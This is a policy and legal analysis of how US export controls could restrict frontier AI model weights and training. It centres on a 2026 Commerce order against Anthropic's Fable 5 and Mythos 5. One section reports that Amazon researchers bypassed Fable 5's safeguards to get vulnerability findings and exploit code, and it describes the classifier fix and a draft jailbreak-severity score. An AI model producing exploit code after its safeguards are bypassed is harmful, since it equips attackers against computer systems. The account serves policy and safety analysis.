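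The 2025 rule's exemption for employees mattered most for halting training, and BIS could leave it out of a new rule. A laboratory would then need licenses before most of its foreign engineers could receive the weights of its largest models. Its American engineers would keep their access, and its foreign engineers could keep working on the training code unless BIS controlled that too. To disrupt a training run, BIS would therefore need to control at least the weights and the source code, and even then the disruption would depend on the laboratory being unable to manage with its American staff.

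### Published weights and the incentive to publish

Anything a company has published is generally outside the EAR. Material counts as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on, which is true of open weights that anyone can download. BIS confirmed in a note to ECCN 4E091 that the entry did not control such weights. It also stated in its conditions for foreign data centers that they should not prevent a company from deliberately publishing weights, data or code.

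BIS extended the exclusion to closed models that were no better than open ones. A closed model fell outside the entry if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. If matching that open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, any closed model trained with fewer would be exempt, and the threshold would effectively have tripled. To give companies some certainty, BIS added that this number should not fall as training methods improved.

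The reasoning was sound enough, since a hostile government gains little by stealing a closed model if it can download an equally good one. But the entry did not distinguish by the developer's nationality, so a Chinese company that published an excellent model would have ended the controls on every less capable American closed model.

The rule made a similar allowance for people who build on open models. They were exempt without publishing anything, as long as their additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation, but the figure in the entry itself was 2.5 × 10²⁵ and would have prevailed.

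To work out where they stood under the rule, companies could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. They could also ask BIS for a formal classification. Estimating how many operations it would take to match a rival's model is difficult, and experts could easily disagree, so a laboratory near the threshold would have had good reason to ask.

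Because of the exclusion, a company facing a control on its weights could avoid it by publishing them. This would usually be a very bad choice for a leading laboratory, because the weights are its most valuable property and anyone could then run the model without paying. A company that is further behind, or that already expects to lose its foreign customers, has less to lose. It might even gain by raising the level below which all closed models are exempt from the control.

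Excluding open-weight models is a serious weakness if the rule's purpose is safety. The rule would control a model that a company keeps on its own servers with safeguards, but not the same model if the company posted it online, where anyone could strip the safeguards out. BIS defended the exclusion based on the facts in January 2025. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best closed models to be more powerful than open ones, and thought that small companies and independent safety researchers gained a lot from open weights.

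BIS also said that it was leaving open weights uncontrolled only "for now" and would keep monitoring the risks. Because the exclusion is in its own regulations, BIS could try to narrow it, but stopping Americans from publishing raises free speech problems, which the government already faced with encryption software in the 1990s.

### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

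That announcement did not remove the rule's text, although many news reports treated it as the end of the rule. ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months while BIS declined to enforce it, and it was still there when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

On November 16, 2026, BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. The rule formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those regulations included ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, so it was rescinded too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave November 19 as the date the rule would be published and take effect.

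Unpublished weights have no entry of their own, so they most likely fall into EAR99, and a laboratory can send them to most countries without a license. To control them now, an official has to write a new entry, which could reuse most of the old text, or tell a particular company by letter that it needs a license.

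## How a control can be imposed overnight

The Commerce Department can send one company an is-informed letter in an afternoon. A new list entry for model weights would bind every American developer, but BIS would need weeks or months to write it. Officials also have options between these two, which differ in what officials must establish first and who has to comply.

| Instrument | Speed | Who has to obey | What officials must find |
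|---|---|---|---|
| Rule proposed for comment | Months or years | Everyone | The control serves the purposes of the statute |
| Interim final rule | In force on publication, after weeks or months of drafting | Everyone | The same |
| Listing under 0Y521 | In force on publication, for one year at first | Everyone | The item may give a significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy justifies control |
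| Interim control under section 4817 | Same day, if sent by letter | The company that gets the letter | The technology is emerging or foundational, and essential to national security |
| Letter under section 744.22(b) | Same day | The company that gets the letter | There is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach certain military intelligence services |

### Published rules

BIS is slowest when it publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final rule. Its July 2024 proposal on Americans who support foreign militaries was still not in force two years later, enough time for a laboratory to train several models.

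An interim final rule takes effect before BIS reviews public comments on it. BIS can usually issue one because ECRA exempts it from most of the law that requires other agencies to seek comments before they act. BIS used interim final rules for the chip controls of October 7, 2022, for its revision of them a year later (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*), and for the original military-intelligence controls (*Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*).

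Even so, someone has to draft a rule that works for every company. The 2025 rule on model weights needed a method for counting operations, a list of favored places, and exemptions for employees and published models. An official worried about a training run that ends next month doesn't have time to draft all of that.

### The 0Y521 holding category

In April 2012, BIS created the 0Y521 series, a faster way to list an item. The series has five entries, including 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. BIS (2022) called it "a temporary holding classification" for items that should be controlled but have no entry yet. In January 2020, BIS used the series to control one kind of AI, software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images.

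Commerce needs Defense and State to agree that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. The law firm Arent Fox noted that BIS would add items without advance notice and would not base its decisions on the items' technical characteristics. BIS could therefore avoid arguing about whether 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold.

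*Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which contains the listings, allows BIS to identify an item by model number or by a broader description that need not be specific to one company. BIS could name a single AI model or describe all models that find and exploit unknown software flaws.

The category is only for items not listed elsewhere on the Commerce Control List, so BIS could use it for model weights only while no other entry, such as ECCN 4E091, covers them.

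Exporters need a license to send a listed item to any country except Canada (BIS 2012). If BIS listed a laboratory's training technology, the laboratory could keep sharing it with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but would need a license to share it with her Indian colleague. BIS also promised to review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Unless BIS extends the listing or moves the item to a permanent entry, the listing lapses after a year and the item returns to EAR99.

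### Emerging technologies under section 4817

Section 4817 of the US Code requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", which Congress did not define. The President must run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain other controls, such as the US Munitions List.

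The process must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. It must also include a public notice and comment period. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described this as an interagency, "regular order" process, which is very different from imposing a control by a letter sent on a Friday evening.

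If a model can break into computer systems, officials should be able to argue easily that it is essential to national security. They would find it harder to address foreign development and the likely effect of a control. If a Chinese laboratory has published a comparable model, restricting the American one would keep very little out of foreign hands.

Officials who want to stop training would find it awkward to discuss the harm to American development, because that harm is their aim. The section only requires them to take the effect into account, so it does not forbid a control that sets American developers back. But if they recorded their reasoning honestly, they would have to state that they expected to slow American AI and considered this a benefit. That would be hard to reconcile with ECRA's stated policy of keeping American leadership in technology.

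Cremean goes further and argues that these factors require any control on AI to be narrow. She thinks agencies have imposed so few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. The government has also moved slowly. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a congressional commission criticized Commerce for asking for comments in January 2019 and August 2020 on which technologies count as emerging and foundational, then taking no further action.

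Section 4817(b)(1) requires the Secretary of Commerce to control the technologies this process identifies. The Secretary can do so through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress thus expected Commerce to use something like an is-informed letter here. It is difficult to say whether Commerce can send one before the departments have identified the technology.

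A government lawyer would say that an interim control is meant for use while the process is still running. A dangerous model could cause harm before a comment period ended, and Congress presumably did not want officials to wait until then to act.

The wording favors the company's reading, though, because the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) includes the comment period. An interim control would still be useful under this reading, because BIS may need months to turn an identification into a regulation, and the letter would restrict the technology in the meantime.

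The government could reply that Congress required the process to include a comment period but did not require a separate one for each technology. Commerce has already asked for public comment on emerging technologies, and Cremean says the government has flagged AI as one of them. This reading is arguable, but comments from 2019 on AI in general are weak support for controlling a particular model in 2026.

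Section 4817 has other limits:

- It covers only "technology". Training code is more naturally software, and the company could dispute whether weights qualify.
- It excludes material protected by section 1702(b) of the emergency powers statute, which includes personal communications and informational materials such as publications. A company could argue that many of a chatbot's answers are informational materials.
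- It lets the Secretary leave alone sales of finished items that a company generally offers to its customers. This does not protect a laboratory that sells access to a model, because the Secretary may still require a license.

### Military intelligence and section 744.22(b)

Several provisions of the EAR restrict items based on how they might be used, and let BIS inform a company that it needs a license. Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers military intelligence. Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a license for specific transfers that carry an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a military-intelligence end use or end user.

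The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers two country groups whose listed intelligence services belong to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian service, so BIS would have to use the neighboring section 744.21 to cover it.

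"Military-intelligence end use" covers only developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining or repairing military items, or building something into them, to support one of these organizations. A GRU office using a chatbot to translate newspapers probably wouldn't count. But BIS does not have to prove an end use if it can point to a risk that the item will reach the organization itself.

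This power is easier to use than section 4817. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS can use it on weights even though they have no entry of their own, and without deciding whether they are software or technology. It does not require a comment period or another department's agreement. Applicants face a presumption of denial, and the only license exception is for certain government transactions.

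The weak point is the link to one of the listed services. BIS could easily show that link for a customer in Shanghai with ties to the Chinese army. For the Canadian engineer, BIS would have to claim that showing her the training code creates an unacceptable risk that the GRU or its equivalents will get it. That claim has some basis, since a spy could recruit anyone with access. But her American colleagues pose the same risk, and showing them the code is not an export.

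### What earlier letters did

According to BIS's guidance to industry (BIS 2024), an is-informed letter must state which items or activities need a license, how to apply and how BIS will review applications. The letter binds only the company that receives it. A company that ignores it faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other export violation.

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* reported that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip at or above roughly the A100's level, and the technology to support or develop the covered products. The government cited the risk of military use. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, disclosed new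 restrictions the same evening as Nvidia, according to Fortune (2022).

Nvidia said the letter put about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales at risk, roughly a tenth of its data center revenue in the previous quarter. It also warned that it might not finish developing the H100 on time, because part of the work was in China and required exports. This is the closest any of these letters came to halting the development of an American product.

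BIS quickly prevented that. By September 1, it had authorized the exports needed to finish the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). It also let Nvidia support its American A100 customers until March 2023 and fill orders through Hong Kong until September 2023. An official who wanted to stop the H100 could have refused these permissions. BIS evidently had not meant to stop it, which suggests that a hastily written letter can disrupt domestic work by accident.

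Lowenstein Sandler (2022) described such letters as rare at the time and identified section 744.21, on military end uses, as the likely basis. The letter gave BIS time to prepare a public rule, the October 2022 chip rule, which it published six weeks later.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20, a chip designed mainly for the Chinese market, to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies headquartered in any of them. The government said its concern this time was a supercomputer in China. On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

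The cost was much larger than in 2022. Nvidia (2025) warned investors of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia's results for the quarter (2025). The company also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips before the quarter ended, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. Nvidia could absorb this because it still made a profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter of the charge. A laboratory that spends far more than it earns might not survive a comparable loss.

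The administration reversed its H20 policy in July as part of a trade truce with China, as Fortune (2025) reported, about three months after imposing a control that was meant to last for the "indefinite future". Lifting a control does not necessarily bring customers back. The administration granted licenses in August, but Nvidia later said that it had made only about $60 million from H20 sales under them.

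BIS sent letters to three suppliers of chip-design software in May 2025. Cadence received its letter on May 23. According to its filing, as quoted by TipRanks, Cadence needed a license to supply certain design software and technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS again cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) had to rely on press reports and a company's public filing to describe the new policy.

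BIS withdrew the letter on July 2, effective immediately, and Cadence began restoring its customers' access, according to TipRanks. Synopsys and Siemens received the same news. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) linked the reversal to a deal in which the United States and China eased restrictions on critical technologies.

BIS withdrew its letter to Cadence after only forty days. The Chinese army was presumably still just as interested in chip design, so either the risk was never as unacceptable as BIS had claimed, or the administration was willing to accept it for something in return. Trading a control away gives the next company a reason to doubt the government's stated grounds, and to lobby or wait instead of changing its plans, though the trade may be sensible diplomacy.

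The public learned of these letters largely because the companies had to inform their shareholders. A privately held laboratory would not have to file a report with the securities regulator. If it received a letter about its foreign engineers and kept quiet, outsiders might never find out.

### One laboratory or the whole industry

To restrict a single laboratory, an official would choose a letter under section 744.22(b) and probably cite section 4817 as a second ground. Commerce cited these two authorities to Anthropic in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. To disrupt training, the letter would have to require a license before any foreign employee received the weights, the private training code or the know-how.

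The laboratory's rivals could carry on as before and hire the engineers it had to take off the project. If the danger lies in frontier training generally, the letter mostly changes which company does the training. The laboratory may also not know how to get the letter withdrawn. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless", and a company cannot fix a safety problem if the government has not said what would count as fixing it.

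Letters can cover a whole industry if it has few enough companies. The May 2025 letters went to the world's three leading suppliers of chip-design software. Few American companies train frontier models, so half a dozen letters would cover most of the field. The letters would not bind a new developer or one that BIS had overlooked, and those developers might not know what the letters required.

Mayer Brown suggests using a 0Y521 listing to give all developers a common standard once the government knows which technical features concern it. This is probably the best quick option for covering the whole industry, but Defense and State would have to agree, Canadians would be exempt, and developers could adjust their models to fall just outside the published description. An interim final rule would avoid the listing's one-year limit and the exemption for Canadians, but it would last only as long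 as the administration supported it. The government abandoned the 2025 rule on weights four months after publishing it.

A determined official would probably do best to copy what BIS did in 2022, when it sent letters first and published a rule some weeks later. The letters would stop the most urgent transfers while BIS drafted the rule. Any laboratory that did not receive a letter would have those weeks to move its foreign engineers onto other work and train Americans to replace them.

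## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two products share one underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending computer systems.

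The government knew about the models before their release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. But relations were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

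### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

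On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no details, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials before the letter arrived that the bypass was narrow. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

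Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter, and The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license", meaning approval of a particular application, before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic also needed a license before releasing either model to its own foreign employees in California. The requirement had no end date. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

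He justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He did not explain what about these two models created the risk. He did not order Anthropic to switch them off for Americans or to stop training any model.

### Why a rule about foreigners became a shutdown

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, for example, may share an office, an internet connection and a company account with American colleagues. Anthropic would have had to ask every business customer to sort its staff by nationality, and it faced criminal penalties if it got this wrong, so it switched both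 models off for everyone.

Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. The people who lost access were therefore mostly users in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States, and Americans.

Lutnick may well have intended this. According to a reporter's post reproduced in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the company couldn't make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The post is thin evidence of a private conversation, but it fits with the demand earlier that day to take both models down within 90 minutes. If the post is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to get a domestic shutdown that export law gave him no obvious power to order directly.

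The same tactic would work much less well on a training run. A laboratory can't sort millions of users by nationality in an evening, but it could list the affected engineers by the next morning, because American employers have to check that each worker is allowed to work in the country. A similar order on a model in training would remove those engineers from the project, and the Americans would keep working.

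### How the order ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on June 14. The next day, the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The two sides then talked almost daily, and Lutnick himself held regular calls with the company.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to these organizations, their foreign employees or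 its own foreign employees.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of partners at any time and to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. But it went only to organizations that the government had approved, while anyone could buy access to Fable 5. The administration evidently cared a great deal about who the users were. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Concern about links to China is a much more ordinary reason for an export control than a flaw in a safeguard.

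Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. The table shows which models Anthropic needed a license to share with each group.

| Group | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | After the lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Foreign employees of the approved organizations | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
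| Other foreign persons, in any country | Both models | Both models | Neither |
| Americans in the United States | Neither, but Anthropic had switched both off | Neither, but Fable 5 was still off | Neither |

Even after June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned only a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The detailed list comes from Anthropic, which presented it partly as an extension of work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell which commitments the government insisted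 on.

Anthropic first fixed the problem that Amazon had reported. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic also made four longer-term commitments:

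- It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the models and the safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on misuse before publication.
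- It will set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

None of these limits what Anthropic may train. The first could delay a release and would show officials a new model sooner, but the model would already be trained. The third could affect training, because chips that the government uses for testing can't train Anthropic's next model at the same time. The company did not say how many chips it would provide.

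Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began drafting a way to score how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed score depends on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind on June 12, which is partly why the two sides disagreed so completely about the same report.

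### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defense of the order, as quoted by Rozenshtein. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. Two days after the order, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company's response had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

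Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

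Anthropic disagreed with almost all of this. It said that the bypass had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that none of them depended on Mythos's special abilities. A company source told Fortune that the government had not mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

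Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code for exploiting the one flaw. If these results are right, the order did little to hold back Chinese military intelligence, which could get the same help from a Chinese model.

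Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described their view fairly, this is awkward for Commerce, because Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks.

The government's best argument is that officials did not yet have two weeks of test results on June 12. They had a report from a serious company about a model that shared its underlying abilities with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. If there was one way past the safeguards, there might have been a worse one. That could justify a short pause while experts investigated. It is a weaker reason to keep Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks if the experts found early on that the problem was small. It isn't clear when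 they reached that view.

### How well the letter fit its legal grounds

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". In an early analysis for Just Security, Egan expected Commerce to rely on its power over activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited section 744.22(b), on military intelligence, and section 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies.

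The military intelligence ground fits the stated fear but not the breadth of the order, because it concerns the services of particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis, but considers the ground's use against every foreign person in the world unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Egan similarly regards the is-informed letter as a familiar method but this one's breadth as new, since earlier letters dealt with specific customers.

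Commerce could answer that the order had to cover everyone because Anthropic didn't know who its users were. An account registered to a dentist in Toronto might be used by Russian military intelligence. This argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, though it would also let Commerce restrict almost any online product a spy might find useful. It is weak for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew who they were.

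Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order better. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The statute requires several departments to identify an emerging technology together, with public comment. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. That is a good answer if the order rests on section 744.22(b), which requires no such review, but under section 4817 it is close to an admission that Commerce did not follow the required process, unless the government can rely on its earlier and much more general work on AI.

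It is also unclear whether the models count as "technology". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the other items that the models were supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

Both grounds also require an export or another transfer, and whether remote use of a model is an export remains in dispute. Rozenshtein, however, considers model weights the cleanest fit for export control, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release of technology. The order therefore had a firmer legal basis for restricting Anthropic's researchers than for restricting the public. Yet the staff restriction on Mythos 5 was among the first things Lutnick dropped, while he kept the legally weaker ban on foreign customers of Fable 5 until June 30.

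ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, was still in the regulations, but Lutnick did not rely on it. It would not have helped him much, because it exempted permanent employees and did not cover API access.

A customer sued to overturn the order on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What happened to training and research

There is no public evidence that the order stopped or delayed a training run. There is also no public record of how many employees lost access or which projects they were working on.

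There is little evidence of how the order affected staff. Axios reported that people at Anthropic felt the effects immediately, because many foreign-born workers there needed access to the company's models. But "foreign-born" includes naturalized citizens and permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover because they are not foreign persons under the rules. Axios also didn't report what the affected workers could no longer do.

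The order probably interfered with some research. For two weeks, an engineer on a work visa could not lawfully receive Mythos 5 without a license, so she could not have examined its weights or adapted it for a new purpose. If her team used the model to write code or run experiments, she probably had to work without it, because Lutnick treated access to a running model as a transfer. Rozenshtein worried that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that had alarmed the government.

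Anthropic still managed to fix the problem during the shutdown. It trained the new classifier, tested it against the reported technique, and had CAISI test it too. Some internal use of Fable 5 almost certainly continued, since it's hard to see how anyone could have done this work without running the model. The company has not said who did the work, but its American employees could have done all of it without a license. A classifier is also far smaller than a frontier model, so the fix doesn't show that a full training run would have gone equally well.

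Work on other models faced fewer obstacles. Lutnick named two finished models, and Anthropic said that access to all its others would not change. Foreign staff could therefore keep using Opus 4.8, an older model. On a plain reading of the letter, they could also have kept working on a successor to Mythos 5 under another name, unless it began as a copy of Mythos 5, because anyone training it further would first have to receive the restricted weights. Mayer Brown describes a broader reading, under which foreign employees who develop or maintain a company's AI systems could need licenses. Nothing public shows that Commerce applied the order this way.

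The two weeks from June 12 to June 26 were also too short to show much about whether a laboratory can manage without its foreign engineers. Frontier training runs last for weeks or months, and a team can usually cover for missing colleagues for two weeks. Anthropic's technical staff spent many of those days in meetings with officials, which must have taken time from other work, but that amounts to a delay at most, not a de facto halt. A six-month license requirement on a model still in training would have been a real test.

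The order may also have cost Anthropic money. The company had to take its newest products off the market some weeks after it confidentially filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of the lost revenue, so it is not known whether the shutdown affected the budget for the company's next model.

### Whether other developers faced the same treatment

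On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration had asked it to do this. Mayer Brown reports that the company called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected to make the model widely available within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that the government reviews it had gone through were not sustainable.

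This was a request, and OpenAI did not report receiving a license requirement. But the administration made the request while Fable 5, the most powerful model Anthropic had offered to the general public, was still offline. A company in OpenAI's position would be foolish to ignore a request from the same officials. In *License to Model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review of models before release really is after what happened to Anthropic.

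The review comes from an executive order of June 2, which told agencies to set up a voluntary system. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path. He named no company, but this was plainly a threat to use export controls again. Because the threat was about dissemination, a company that kept its new model to itself would have little to fear from it.

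By the time of that hearing, no other developer had publicly reported a letter like Anthropic's. The rest of the year is less certain, because is-informed letters are confidential and a private company may prefer to negotiate quietly. The rule BIS published in November did not create a general license requirement for finished models or for training them.

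## License requirements for foreign researchers at AI labs

On the night of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the same restrictions on other laboratories could even make developing frontier models illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Whether he was right depends on how many of those people are foreign persons in the legal sense, how quickly BIS would license them, and how much their colleagues could do without them.

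### Who counts as a foreign person

Immigration status, not birthplace, determines who is a foreign person. An engineer born in Shanghai who has become a US citizen can see anything her American-born colleagues can. So can a German permanent resident (green card holder) or a Syrian with asylum. Engineers on H-1B or O-1 visas, the usual work visas for highly skilled staff, are foreign persons, as are recent graduates working on student visas. Green card applicants remain foreign persons until the government approves their applications, which can take years.

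It is easy to misjudge who the order covers. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* listed senior Anthropic staff of foreign origin who might lose access. It reported that one of them held EB-1 status, a green card category, so the order may not have covered that person.

BIS treats a release to a foreign researcher as an export to the researcher's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's stricter rules for weapons also consider earlier citizenships.

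The June order required Anthropic to get a license for foreign persons of every nationality. Nationality would matter if BIS used a 0Y521 listing, the temporary category for items that have no entry on the control list yet. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *Regional stability* exempts Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from the type of control these listings use, so a laboratory could probably keep British and Australian engineers on the project without a license, as well as Canadians.

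AI labs already know much of this about their staff, because a company that sponsors someone for an H-1B visa must certify on the immigration form whether it needs an export license to share its technology with that person.

### What a laboratory would have to keep from them

A lab may have to restrict foreign engineers' access to some of the model's outputs, as well as to private code, training methods and weights.

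Before releasing a model, a laboratory tests whether it will help with things like hacking or chemical weapons. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it, especially as internal models tend to be more capable and less restricted than public ones. The article recommends logging what employees ask the model and what it answers, because the logs other industries keep of who opened which file would miss information that the model produces but nobody has stored in a file.

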